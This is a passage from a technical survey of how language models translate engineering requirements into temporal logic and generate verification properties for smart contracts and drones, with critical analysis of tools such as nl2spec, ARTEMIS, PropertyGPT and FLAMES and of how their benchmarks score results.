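*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) prompts the model with two solved examples. Each gives the sentence, an explanation, a dictionary that pairs fragments of English with fragments of logic, and finally the complete formula. The model then follows the same steps for a new sentence. One example is a rule that keeps two grants, `g0` and `g1`, from holding together until permission `a` arrives. The dictionary pairs the phrase "do not hold at the same time" with `¬(g0 ∧ g1)`, and the complete formula is `G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a)`. The tool runs the prompt several times and displays the most common result, with the share of runs that produced it as a confidence score.

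To test nl2spec, the team asked five experts for sentences they thought would be hard for a neural translator, and received 36. Before users made any corrections, nl2spec correctly translated 16 of them (44.4 percent) with Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, and 5 with the open model Bloom. A language model fine-tuned for the task correctly translated 2. When the team replaced the prompt's examples with four of the 36 sentences, Codex's score rose to 21. But those four stayed in the test, and Codex had previously failed on three of them, so the real improvement may be as small as two sentences.

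The fragments carry useful information. Codex translated 11 sentences that Bloom could not, and Bloom translated 4 of them when it was given Codex's fragments.

In nl2spec the model still writes the final formula freely, and nothing forces it to use its own fragments. A later tool, SynthTL, closes that gap by having a program assemble the fragments, but this works only if each piece of the sentence corresponds to one piece of the formula. The autopilot requirement shows why it often does not. Plain LTL has no `rise`, so the "upon, at the next point" reading, with `a` for `armed ∧ limit`, becomes

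`(a → X pullup) ∧ G(¬a ∧ X a → X X pullup)`

Here `a` occurs three times, once negated, and the pull-up appears under one X in one place and under two in another. No single part of this formula translates "exceeding sensor limits". Mendoza and colleagues found that SynthTL could not split 101 requirements in their test data for this kind of reason, and its accuracy on them was zero.

### Replacing domain phrases with placeholders

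Another approach, NL2TL (2023), separates the logic of a sentence from its vocabulary. An LLM first replaces each domain phrase with a placeholder. A smaller model, trained on sentences with such placeholders, then writes the formula, and the original phrases are put back at the end. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "You have an apple until you eat it", which becomes "prop1 until prop2" and then `prop1 U prop2`. The autopilot sentence would become something like "prop1 shall latch prop2 when prop3". Translating it would require no knowledge of aeronautics, but would still require interpreting "latch".

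NL2TL assumes that each placeholder stands for one proposition, but in the autopilot sentence, prop3 stands for a combination of three, two of them negated. Mendoza and colleagues had to add another prompt to NL2TL before they could test it on their data.

Many evaluations leave out a further step called grounding, which connects each phrase to a name that the system uses, such as a variable in its software. Checking a formula against a real system requires this step. Lockheed Martin's sentence makes it easier by giving the variable `apfail` in brackets, but most sentences don't include the system's names. English and colleagues built a test dataset, VLTL-Bench, to score each step separately. It covers a warehouse robot, a rescue robot and traffic lights. In one warehouse sentence, the model must work out that "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" means `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

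NL2TL had an accuracy of 100 percent on all three sets when the sentences it received already contained the correct placeholders. When GPT models handled the placeholders and grounding, accuracy fell to 54.4 percent for the rescue robot, 60.1 percent for traffic lights and 46.2 percent for the warehouse. A tool with a published accuracy of 100 percent can therefore get about half of its formulas wrong in use.

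Even these lower figures seem too high. The best model grounded every phrase correctly in only 13 percent of the warehouse sentences, so 46.2 percent of the complete formulas can hardly have been right. The end-to-end scores almost exactly match the share of formulas that accepted one sample trace of good behaviour and rejected one of bad behaviour, a test that a wrong formula can also pass. On the other hand, the data are artificial. The team filled 43 sentence templates with random actions and objects under deliberately odd names, such as "long chair" for a bench, which a real manual would rarely use. The GPT models tested were also small or old, and the strongest was GPT-4.1 mini.

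### An intermediate language with fixed rules

In the most structured methods, the model writes in a structured language such as FRETish, and fixed rules derive the temporal logic formula from that. A FRETish requirement has six fields, of which only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

| Field | What it states | Autopilot requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | when the requirement is in force | while !standby & support & !fail |
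| Condition | what triggers the response | upon limit |
| Component | which part of the system must act | the autopilot |
| Shall | that the behaviour is compulsory | shall |
| Timing | when the response must come | at the next point |
| Response | what must then be true | pullup |

Changing "upon" to "whenever" in the second row produces a different formula. The model never has to write the nested X's from the previous section's formula, because FRET's rules supply them.

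ARTEMIS prompts the model once for a small tree. Each node holds a fragment of the original sentence and a list of FRETish phrases that could translate it. In the autopilot example, the top node has one phrase, which gives the scope. The node below it has "upon limit" and "whenever limit", and the lowest node has the nine timings. A program combines the phrases in every permitted way and translates each result. ARTEMIS then narrows down the translations by asking a person questions.

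Mendoza and colleagues tested the translation step on 218 real requirements in five sets, covering a medical ventilator, robots in the nuclear industry, Lockheed Martin's autopilot, an indoor positioning system, and a mixture of driving, robotics and electronics. Each method produced ten well-formed formulas per requirement and succeeded if at least one was logically equivalent to a formula that experts had judged plausible. ARTEMIS's success rate was 1.57 times that of the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times with GPT-4.1.

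ARTEMIS's lead was widest on the more complicated formulas. On those from the robot set, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 38 percent of the requirements with ARTEMIS and on none with any other method. On the mixed set, where every requirement had only one plausible formula, GPT-4.1 gained nothing from ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS also did better overall than a method that gave the model a list of every LTL template the structured language can express. So the advantage seems to come from letting the model choose between English phrases, not just from giving it a list of templates.

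The test favored ARTEMIS in one way, because the reference formulas for each set came from the same structured language that ARTEMIS used on it, so every requirement was certain to fit that language. But ARTEMIS was also at a disadvantage, because it worked without solved examples while several competitors had them.

The ratios also leave out the absolute success rates, which were modest. With ten attempts at each of the 101 requirements that SynthTL could not split, ARTEMIS succeeded on 61 percent using Gemini and 27 percent using GPT-4.1. Even with up to 1,000 attempts using Gemini, 14 percent of all the requirements still had no plausible formula.

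Req2LTL, the tool that Ma and colleagues built for their spacecraft requirements, uses an intermediate language of a different kind. They call it OnionL, because requirements have layers. It represents a requirement as a tree with three sorts of node:

- A *scope* applies to everything beneath it. It can be temporal ("globally", "eventually", "next") or an operating mode, which becomes the "if" part of an implication.
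- A *relation* joins two branches with "and", "or", "implies" or a form of "until".
- An *atomic proposition* sits at the end of a branch, with separate slots for the component, the variable, the comparison sign and the value.

The model identifies the outermost scope, then splits the rest repeatedly until only atomic propositions are left. A program checks the resulting tree, for instance that every "and" has two branches, and translates it from the bottom up. One reading of the autopilot sentence would be a "globally" node over the mode `armed`, then an implication from `limit` to "next `pullup`". This translates to `G(armed → (limit → X pullup))`, which is equivalent to the formula in the bottom row of the first table.

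OnionL is closer to LTL than FRETish is. Its nodes are mostly LTL operators with English names, and it has no separate element for "upon". The rules guarantee that the operators combine validly, but the model still has to choose the right ones.

Two experts judged that Req2LTL with GPT-4o translated 88.4 percent of the 112 spacecraft requirements correctly, and all its formulas were well-formed. With DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 86.6 percent. Removing OnionL lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 65.2 percent. Keeping OnionL but using a single prompt for the whole tree lowered it further, to 58.9 percent. OnionL evidently helped GPT-4o only when the model built the tree in steps.

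Ma and colleagues used a template closer to FRETish in their 2026 study of satellite software, which also used the dictionary of engineering phrases. The template has fields for working mode, condition, component, "shall", timing and action. Unlike FRETish, it makes timing compulsory, which prevents the model from silently skipping it. Recall fell from 88 to 54 percent without the template, but only to 70 percent without the dictionary.

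Here is what the methods achieved on the two sets of space requirements, all with GPT-4o and without any corrections by users.

| Method | 112 spacecraft requirements, correct | 79 satellite requirements, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 43.8% | 36% |
| Fragments (nl2spec) | 56.3% | 61% |
| Placeholders (NL2TL) | 65.2% | not tested |
| Intermediate language | 88.4% | 88% |

In both columns, accuracy rises with the amount of structure. But overlapping teams ran the two studies, and they designed the winning tool in each for this kind of document. The 112 requirements also exclude any with an explicit time limit, so the rule about landing within 30 seconds would not have qualified.

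One requirement in the satellite study is that the computer must switch immediately to its star tracker if the satellite is in inertial navigation mode and has had no signal from the BeiDou positioning satellites for more than 12.8 seconds. The template's rules translate "immediately" as "in the same state", so the formula has the form `G(mode ∧ no_signal ∧ timer > 12.8 → star_tracker)`. When the model worked with nl2spec, it wrote `F star_tracker`, which requires the switch to happen eventually but sets no deadline. For changes of working mode, the template's rules use "next" instead, because software running in fixed cycles updates its state in the following cycle. Both timings that the autopilot sentence leaves open therefore appear in one project, and the right one depends on how the software works.

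### How researchers score a translation

The same tool can score very differently on different tests. Using GPT-4o, nl2spec scored about 90 percent on three academic collections of short sentences but 56.3 percent on the spacecraft requirements. The spacecraft sentences are almost three times as long, and 63 percent of them have conditions nested at least two levels deep, compared with 10 percent of the academic ones. On the academic collections, Req2LTL had no advantage over NL2TL. But the scoring rules also differed between the tests, and they affect the results nearly as much as the sentences do.

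The crudest rule is to compare the formula's text with the reference. Requiring an exact match rejects `G(¬a ∨ b)` when the reference is `G(a → b)`, although the two mean the same. Some studies report BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of symbols. BLEU can give a wrong formula a high score, since replacing one F with a G barely changes the score even though it completely changes the requirement. GPT-4o's direct translations of the spacecraft requirements had a BLEU score of 0.76 out of 1, though fewer than half of them were correct.

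Logical equivalence is a better test. A program searches for a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids, and if none exists, the formulas mean the same thing. Both formulas must use the same proposition names, so researchers usually give the model a list of names in advance. Mendoza and colleagues did so for every method they compared. The list removes the grounding problem that VLTL-Bench exposed, but it also gives the model hints about what the formula should contain. An engineer starting from a manual won't have this list unless someone writes it.

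Checking equivalence also requires a reference formula, and an ambiguous sentence has more than one. Cosler and colleagues accepted only the meaning intended by the expert who wrote the sentence, although at least 9 of their 36 sentences were ambiguous. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant `G(a → (b ∨ X b))`, so the tool's answer, `G(a → X X b)`, counted as wrong. Many readers would accept neither formula and expect b to hold in both of the following steps. Mendoza and colleagues instead had experts list every reasonable reading, up to 64 for one ventilator requirement. This is a fairer test, but a success then means only that one of ten generated formulas matched one of perhaps dozens of reference formulas, not necessarily the one the project needs.

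In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used data sets before testing their own tool on them. In one, 76 percent of the test pairs also appeared in the training data. In two others, the reference formulas consistently used a loose reading of words such as "first". For example, the formula for an instruction to go first to one place and then to another still allowed the robot to visit the second place before the first. A tool trained on these pairs learns the loose reading, while a model that reads "first" strictly scores lower. When the team removed the pairs on which the two readings differ, the accuracy of ordinary prompting rose from 76.5 to 97.4 percent on one set and from 86.2 to 93.4 percent on the other, so most of the apparent errors on the first of these two sets had come from the loose reading in the reference formulas.

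Expert judgement can handle ambiguity and unexpected names, because a person can accept a formula that matches no reference. But it is slow and depends on the expert. Even a panel of experts and a senior engineer approved a reference formula for the two-module spacecraft that contained an unwanted "until".

### What newer models change

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, from August 2026, tested six off-the-shelf models, all released in 2025, on 15 requirements from real software projects. The prompt contained two solved examples, and the models had to define their own propositions. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was correct on 83 percent of single attempts, Gemini 3 Pro on 81 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75 percent. GPT 5-mini scored lowest, at 63 percent. Within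 five attempts, each model produced a correct formula for either 87 or 93 percent of the requirements.

These results, from direct prompting, are far above GPT-4o's 36 to 44 percent on the space requirements, but the sentences were different and 15 is a small sample. The kinds of error are more informative than the percentages. Only two formulas had faulty syntax, and six misused an operator. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a proposition badly (29), for instance by combining several conditions into one.

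The requirement with the worst results, 17 percent, permits a manual override except under two conditions. A typical answer was `G(a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h → X p)`, where `a` means that the relevant control mode is active, `e` and `h` are the exceptions, and `p` means that the system permits an override. This formula requires the system to permit an override when neither exception applies, but it doesn't forbid one when an exception does apply. A system that always permitted the override would satisfy it. An intermediate language would not necessarily prevent this mistake. "Whenever a & !e & !h, at the next point p" is valid FRETish, and the rules would translate it into the same wrong formula.

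NeuroSTAR instead looks for such mistakes by checking where different formulas for the same requirement disagree. It runs two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, at two settings each to produce four formulas. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts or rejects it. The program then compares the automata to find traces that some accept and others reject. Kimi judges whether the English text allows each of these traces. The models use these verdicts to revise their formulas, and the cycle repeats until the formulas agree closely enough. If the models produce the same wrong formula all four times at the start, the tool finds no disagreement and accepts it.

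Saha and colleagues report an improvement of 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best system on unambiguous data. Compared with ordinary prompting of the same two models, their results range from 0.7 points worse to 5.4 points better across their data sets. Current models already handle short sentences with supplied names so well that there is little room for improvement.

The team also tried longer texts, using 108 sections of Virginia's driving law that average 273 words, compared with 9 in one of the standard data sets. The four initial formulas agreed in meaning for 25 percent of the sections, against 87 percent for the short sentences. No reference formulas exist for these laws, so the researchers took one trace that each final formula forbids and asked people whether it breaks the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections, or 83.9 percent. A correct formula would pass this test, but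 so would one that forbids a single offence and ignores the rest of the section.

Neither of these 2026 tests includes an intermediate language, so the evidence for such languages comes from older models. Among those, stronger models gained somewhat less. On the satellite requirements, the structured method raised recall by 62 points for GPT-3.5 and by 52 for GPT-4o. With it, GPT-3.5 reached 78 percent, more than double what GPT-4o achieved by direct prompting. If the trend continues, models that rarely misplace an operator will gain little accuracy on short sentences and will benefit mainly on long, nested requirements.

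A stronger model can't determine whether the autopilot sentence means "upon" or "whenever", because the sentence doesn't contain that information. The structured version shows engineers the choice in plain English. It would be harder to notice in a formula, where it depends on the placement of an X operator.

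## Generating properties for smart contracts from code and expert examples

When a program has no written requirements to translate, a language model can generate properties from the code and from properties that experts wrote for similar programs. Researchers developed this method on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can call a contract's public functions by sending a transaction.

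Smart contracts suited the method partly because the code is very nearly the whole system, with no motors or sensors to model. Mistakes are expensive and hard to patch once a contract is on the blockchain, so owners pay for audits. Auditors had also published hundreds of formal properties alongside the code they describe.

BeautyChain, a contract for a digital token, had a bug that such a property can catch. Its function `batchTransfer` paid several receivers the same amount, after multiplying that amount by the number of receivers and checking that the sender owned the total. Integers in these contracts run up to 2^256 − 1 and then wrap around to zero. In April 2018 an attacker named two receivers and an amount of 2^255, so the total wrapped to zero, the check passed, and each receiver got 2^255 newly created tokens. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla,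 Afrin and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about $900 million.

The theft violates the postcondition `sum(balances) = old(sum(balances))`, where `old` gives a value from before the call. A transfer should move tokens without creating new ones. Someone who had never seen BeautyChain could have written this property, because it holds for most tokens.

### How PropertyGPT adapts an expert's property

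Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to automate this kind of borrowing in *PropertyGPT*, a tool they presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They collected 623 properties that experts had written for 23 projects on the platform of Certora, a verification company.

PropertyGPT builds its library by computing an embedding of the code each property was written for. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. The tool embeds the code rather than the properties because a new contract has no properties yet, so the tool can search only by the contract's code.

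The tool also embeds the function to be tested, compares it with every entry and retrieves the properties whose code exceeds a similarity threshold, such as 0.8. There are typically 10 to 20 of these, and GPT-4 Turbo adapts them one at a time. Each prompt contains the new function, one expert property as an example, and an instruction to write the corresponding property for the new function. The model writes in a small language that extends Solidity, the usual programming language for smart contracts, with invariants, preconditions, postconditions and rules. A rule assumes some conditions, calls one or more functions and asserts what must then be true. The language has no temporal operators and can express only safety properties.

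When a property doesn't compile, the tool passes the compiler's error message to the model, which revises the property, repeating this for up to nine rounds. In the team's test, 63 percent of 370 properties compiled at the first attempt and 87 percent after revision. Most of the 49 that still failed used undeclared variables. The tool also detects properties that compile but never call the function under test, and has the model add the call.

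Repair also risks changing a property's meaning without causing a compiler error. The prompt tells the model to delete a line that depends on a nonexistent variable if it finds no substitute. Deleting an assertion weakens the property, while deleting an assumption strengthens it.

Next, the tool ranks the properties that compile, using this score:

`Score = 0.134 · X_raw + 0.556 · X_summary + 0.141 · Y_raw + 0.168 · Y_summary`

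The X terms measure how similar the new code is to the code behind the expert's example, and the Y terms measure how similar the new property is to the expert's property. "Raw" terms compare the texts themselves, while "summary" terms compare a model's plain-language descriptions of them. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights by linear regression on 3,622 generated properties, so that the score would predict how closely a property resembles the one an expert had written for the same function.

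The score predicts that resemblance only weakly, explaining about 13 percent of the variation. The two X terms, which make up 69 percent of the weight, do not depend on the generated property. A poor adaptation from a very similar contract can therefore rank above a good one from a less similar contract. No term measures whether the property is true. Still, the team found that keeping the two top-ranked properties balanced recall and precision better than keeping only the first or keeping more than two.

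The last step is to prove or refute each property. The prover executes the function symbolically, with unknowns in place of concrete values, and computes its strongest postcondition, `sp`. This is the most precise statement one can make about the state after the call, given what was true before it. A function f with precondition p satisfies postcondition q if, for every state s that the contract can reach,

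`sp(f, p ∧ s) → q`

The prover first checks the property with the contract's variables free to take any values. If the property holds, it is proved. If not, the violation may start from a state that the contract can never reach, so the prover searches for a reachable counterexample, to a depth of three, with at most five passes through any loop. It ignores runs that revert, in which the contract cancels the transaction and undoes its effects. A person then inspects any counterexample to decide whether it reveals a real vulnerability.

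### What the tests found

The team held back 90 expert properties, ten for each of nine projects, and used the rest as the library. Two authors judged by hand which generated properties were equivalent to the held-back ones, because no program can compare Certora's language with PropertyGPT's. Recall was 80 percent, or about 72 of the 90, and precision was 64 percent.

An unmatched property counts as a false positive here even if it is true. Suppose the ten properties for a token include "a transfer leaves the total supply unchanged" and the model also writes "a transfer to oneself changes no balance". The second property matches nothing on the list, so it lowers the precision. An expert might have written that property too, because some projects had far more than ten and only ten were sampled. Liu and colleagues report that the unmatched properties generally held as well. The share of true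 properties is therefore probably well above 64 percent, although a true property can still be useless.

The recall figure may overstate the tool's ability, because the library was unusually close to the test material. Ten of the 23 projects, with 218 of the 623 properties, come from a single developer, Aave. On OpenZeppelin, a collection of standard components for building contracts, the tool reproduced only one of the ten properties (the paper's text gives two). This is probably because PropertyGPT's language is simpler than the one the experts used. In an example the paper gives from OpenZeppelin's vote-counting code, the expert property hooks into individual writes to the contract's storage, below the level of Solidity. PropertyGPT's language has no such hooks, so the model could not state the same property directly.

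The team put all 623 properties in the library for the remaining tests. PropertyGPT detected 9 of 13 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. GPTScan, which uses a language model to look for known kinds of bug without proving any property, detected 5, and Mythril, the best of the conventional tools, detected 3. Two of the four vulnerabilities PropertyGPT missed involved poor random numbers and an unsafe way of running another contract's code, and the team did not know what property would express correct behaviour in these cases.

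The tool also detected 17 of 24 past attacks, including the one on BeautyChain. The team chose the 24 from a published set of 60, leaving out eight attacks that manipulated prices, because simple invariants may be unable to catch them, and eleven that a standard safeguard would have prevented. GPT-4 Turbo may have read about some of the cases during training, since the BeautyChain theft had been public for almost six years. On average, the tool took 12 minutes to generate 16 properties for a project and 34 seconds to check them.

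That objection does not apply to the new bugs. The team ran PropertyGPT on four projects that offered rewards for bug reports and submitted 22 findings. The projects confirmed and fixed 12 of them and paid $8,256.

### Two of the new bugs

Liu and colleagues describe two of these bugs in detail. One is in `withdrawForwardFee`, a function through which a group of validators withdraw fees that the contract has collected for them. The function checks that total withdrawals do not exceed total fees, but not how much each validator has taken, so one of them can take everyone's share. According to the paper, PropertyGPT found this because the following postcondition failed (with the variable names shortened):

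`fees − withdrawn = old(fees) − old(withdrawn) − amount`

This formula covers only totals, not a validator's share, and the function as printed satisfies it. Suppose the contract has collected 100 and paid out 40, and a validator withdraws 10. The function raises `withdrawn` to 50 and leaves `fees` unchanged, so both sides equal 50. If the validator instead takes all of the remaining 60, both sides equal 0 and the formula still holds. The paper prints a simplified contract, and the prover may have analysed something different, but the published example does not show how the postcondition exposed the bug.

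The bug does violate the property "no validator withdraws more than their share", but the model could hardly have written that property. The bug is that the printed contract has no variable for a validator's share or past withdrawals. The property needs such variables, and the prompt forbids any that the code does not define.

The other example is more convincing because its property separates the faulty contract from a corrected one. `addEnvelope` stores a bundle of tokens under an identifier the caller chooses. It doesn't check whether the identifier is already in use, so a caller can overwrite somebody else's bundle. The generated rule looks up an identifier, calls the function, and asserts that the caller is now the bundle's creator and that no bundle existed under that identifier before. The assertion fails whenever one did exist. In a corrected contract, the call would revert in that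 situation, and the rule would hold because the prover ignores reverted runs.

### When the code is the only source

The postcondition for `withdrawForwardFee` is essentially the function's own arithmetic rewritten as an equation. A model that derives properties from code can easily produce such restatements, which make the argument for correctness circular. Suppose a programmer types 300 instead of 30 in a drone's landing routine, giving the drone five minutes to begin landing instead of 30 seconds. If the model copies `deadline = now + 300` from the code into the postcondition, the prover will produce a valid proof without detecting the error.

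*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts*, by Wahid, Hassan and colleagues (2026), contains an extreme case. One function in its test material reverses the order of the bytes in a number. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a test that calls the function twice on the same random input and checks that the results are equal. The test handles the input zero separately. For every other input, a function passes if it returns the same result both times, even if it doesn't reverse the bytes.

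Gemini also wrote a test for this function with specific expected answers. One answer was wrong, so the test failed on the original code, and the team rightly excluded it. But if the function had contained a bug, keeping only the tests that pass would have discarded the ones that exposed it.

Borrowing properties from experts partly solves this problem, because the expected behavior then comes from outside the program. A conservation rule borrowed from another token contradicts the faulty multiplication in BeautyChain's code, which a faithful description of the code would include. But the model sees the faulty code while it adapts the rule, and may change the rule to fit. The library can also supply only properties that many contracts share, which wouldn't include how a particular project meant to divide its fees among validators.

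### How many planted errors the properties catch

Wahid and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how strong the generated properties were. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `+=` with `-=`. The mutation score is the percentage of changed programs that fail at least one test, excluding those that behave the same as the original. The programs were small utility contracts from Solady, a widely used open-source library. The study appeared in July 2026 but tested models from 2024.

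| Model | Instructions only | Three chained prompts | Two retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.6% | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5% | 26.0% | 8.9% |

Solady's own human-written tests scored 31.7 percent. The chained prompts, which had the model explain each function, list properties in English, and then turn the list into code, worked best for all three models. Retrieving examples, the basis of PropertyGPT, roughly halved the scores of two models compared with plain instructions. Wahid and colleagues suggest that the examples caused the drop. They drew them from the same few dozen utility contracts and set no minimum similarity, so the two most similar examples often had little to do with the contract under test.

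The averages make the gap between Gemini and the human tests look more certain than it is. Each average leaves out the contracts for which that model produced no usable tests, so the averages cover different sets of contracts. Scores for individual contracts also vary widely. On one that checks digital signatures, Gemini scored 62.5 percent and the human tests scored 8.3 percent.

Mutation testing has the same circularity, because it assumes the original program is correct and scores properties by how well they detect changes to it. A property that exactly reproduced an existing bug would score well, since it would fail as soon as a mutation changed the buggy behaviour.

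### Learning from developers' own checks

*FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the checks that developers write into their contracts, rather than retrieving expert properties. In Solidity, the statement `require(condition)` cancels the transaction if the condition is false, so each condition is a small property that the contract enforces while it runs. The team gathered 514,506 distinct source files containing about 5.3 million such statements. They hid one condition in each of 100,000 files and trained CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the missing condition. To protect a new contract, the tool inserts an empty `require` at the start or end of a function and the model supplies the condition.

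On 5,000 hidden conditions chosen to be difficult, 96.7 percent of the trained model's answers compiled, compared with 62.6 percent for the original CodeLlama. The trained model's answers were identical or logically equivalent to the developer's condition in 44.5 percent of cases, compared with 23.5 percent for the original.

Some of the other answers were nearly correct. One developer had limited a token's combined trading fees to 25, but the model wrote 50, which is too weak. Developers can choose such a limit freely, so the surrounding code may not reveal it. Another developer had required buyers to pay at least the price, but the model required exactly the price, which is too strong if the contract is meant to accept overpayment.

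The team then tried FLAMES on 108 vulnerable contracts, each with a working exploit and a set of functional tests. In its best configurations, it stopped 22 of the exploits without breaking any functional tests, and the untrained model stopped 16. Training thus helped much more with writing valid conditions than with stopping attacks.

One failure involves `CashOut`, a function that sends a user money before it reduces the user's balance. A malicious recipient can call the function again as soon as the money arrives, while the balance is unchanged, and repeat this many times. FLAMES required the amount to be greater than zero at the start and the remaining balance to be at least the minimum deposit at the end. Developers often write conditions like these, and both are harmless, but an attacker who withdraws small amounts satisfies them and still takes the money.

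### Whether the right property would have stopped real thefts

Bobadilla and colleagues asked whether any invariant would have prevented known attacks on Ethereum, a major smart-contract platform. For each attack, two of the researchers independently spent up to eight hours using the published analyses to write a condition that would block it. They then added the condition to the contract and replayed the attack. Their August 2026 paper reports that they were able to block all 28 attacks. The BeautyChain attack required only one line, `value ≤ (2^256 − 1) / count`.

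The paper acknowledges that the perfect score follows from how the team built the set. They failed to write a suitable condition for 25 other attacks, partly because they did not know the projects well enough. So people with full knowledge of the attack wrote a suitable condition in about half of the cases.

People often write specifications that are too strong, even when they know exactly which attack they want to stop. The team also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see how the conditions would have affected ordinary users. The outcome stayed the same for 98.3 percent of them, but two busy contracts account for 93 percent of all the transactions. Among the remaining 7,838, the conditions changed the outcome of 19 percent. The team traced some of these changes to earlier attacks or to uses that the designers had never intended, but most affected legitimate users. At Yearn, an investment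 service, the condition allowed only the project's governors to call a certain function, which locked out the automated account that routinely called it and affected 88 of 93 transactions.

The team then ran three automatic tools on the 28 contracts. InvCon and InvCon+, which infer properties largely from past transactions, reproduced none of the 28 conditions. FLAMES suggested conditions for every contract and reproduced two of the 28. This count is strict because it excludes different conditions that might also have blocked the attacks. Martin Monperrus co-wrote both this study and the FLAMES paper, so the low score did not come from a rival group.

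This comparison did not include PropertyGPT, and its 17 detections out of 24 are not directly comparable with two of 28. PropertyGPT got credit when a violated property pointed to the vulnerability, while FLAMES had to reproduce a particular condition. The attacks also differed, because PropertyGPT's test set excluded price manipulation, while checks on prices and exchange rates were the largest group of the 28 conditions, with eight cases.

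### What carries over to drones

The 2024 proposal for unmanned aerial systems named PropertyGPT as its model. A drone version could reuse much of PropertyGPT's method, because retrieval works on any text that an embedding model can compare. PropertyGPT's score gives the summary of the code about four times the weight of the code itself, which suggests that a drone version could search by a plain description of a flight mode. A property of ArduPilot's return-to-launch mode could then serve as the example for the equivalent mode in PX4, even though the two programs share little code.

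Compiler feedback is just as easy to transfer, but it will probably help less with newer models, which rarely make syntax errors. Checking every name against the vehicle's real variables and parameters should help more, because undeclared variables caused most of the failures that PropertyGPT could not repair. Ranking would also work once its weights were refitted on drone data, but a high score would still mean only that a property resembles one written by an expert.

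The library is harder to replace. Nearly all open-source drone projects describe their expected behaviour in ordinary language, so there are no audit reports with formulas to collect. Li and colleagues wrote 603 reference formulas from manuals, close to PropertyGPT's 623, but theirs are not backed by an audit of the code. The Solady results show that retrieval from a small library can be worse than no retrieval. Drone properties are also harder to reuse. Conservation of tokens applies to most tokens without change, whereas a maximum climb rate of 2.5 metres per second applies to one vehicle in one mode.

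The greater obstacle is that a drone's behavior also depends on its physical surroundings. The rules of the blockchain determine what a transaction does to a contract, so Bobadilla and colleagues could replay more than 100,000 old transactions and reproduce the original outcome of all but 296. Nobody can replay a flight with the same gusts and sensor noise. A proof that the software sets `deadline = now + 30` and issues the landing command in time does not guarantee that the drone will descend as commanded.

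Contracts have a mild form of this problem wherever they depend on something outside their own code. PropertyGPT's prover cannot determine what other contracts will do, so it assumes that calls to them succeed and may return any value. For Inverse Finance, a lending service that lost $1.26 million, Bobadilla and colleagues had to choose how far a reported price could differ from a reference value. They chose 10 percent, but ordinary market swings exceeded that limit so often that the condition disrupted 41 of 49 earlier transactions. Many safety properties for drones contain numbers that are just as hard to choose.

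## Adding flight physics to specifications for drones

Under the landing rule in ArduPilot's manual, a drone descends at one speed until it is 10 metres up and at a slower speed from there to the ground. The owner can change both speeds. Zhang and colleagues, who introduce RVSPEC with this example, use 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second. The manual gives every number a translator needs.

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, wrote 56 formulas by hand for three drone control programs. Two of them express the landing rule:

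`G(Mode = LAND ∧ ALT ≥ 10 → Speed_vertical = WPNAV_SPEED_DN)`

`G(Mode = LAND ∧ ALT < 10 → Speed_vertical = LAND_SPEED)`

The names in capitals on the right are the two speed settings. Both formulas match the text, but every real drone violates them. A drone descending at 1.0 m/s as it passes 10 metres cannot slow to 0.5 m/s instantly, because it has mass and its motors take time to respond. In the flights and simulations that Zhang and colleagues compared, the drone needed about a metre to slow down, which takes 1.3 seconds at a steady deceleration.

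The formulas also fail away from the 10-metre line. A hovering drone that enters landing mode has a vertical speed of zero, and so does a drone that has just touched down. According to ArduPilot's *Land Mode*, the drone stays in landing mode for about a second on the ground before the software registers the landing. Even in a steady descent, a gust that changes the speed from 1.00 to 0.98 m/s violates the equality.

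Kim and colleagues' testing tool, PGFuzz, treats a formula violation as a possible bug. In one hour of testing, the upper landing formula produced 219 false alarms and the lower one 69. Zhang and colleagues judged that 29 of the 56 formulas inaccurately describe how the vehicles physically behave.

Rules about the software's own decisions need less physics. One of PGFuzz's formulas permits the drone to release its parachute only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not doing acrobatics. Kim and colleagues used this formula to find that ArduPilot checked only the altitude when a user released the parachute by hand. The other three checks were missing from the code, so wind or servo lag could not explain the violation.

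PGFuzz made some allowance for physics. The manual gives no time limit for stopping in brake mode, so the team put a simulated drone into the mode 100 times, changing an input at random each time, and used the longest stopping time, 12.7 seconds, as the limit. They also smoothed the sensor readings before checking them, but left exact equalities in many of the formulas.

*AutoSpec* (Zhang and Kim, 2025) was the first attempt to have language models supply physical context. One LLM agent extracts the rules from the documentation, another looks for physical and configuration limits, such as thresholds for motor signals, and a third combines the two into a formula. AutoSpec reached 87 percent accuracy on ArduPilot and PX4, compared with 18 percent for a single model. However, it takes its physical context from documents, and ArduPilot's manual does not include the one-metre distance that a drone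 needs to slow down. RVSPEC, which Zhang and Kim presented with two aerospace engineers in 2026, obtains such figures from flights.

### How RVSPEC measures a vehicle's behaviour

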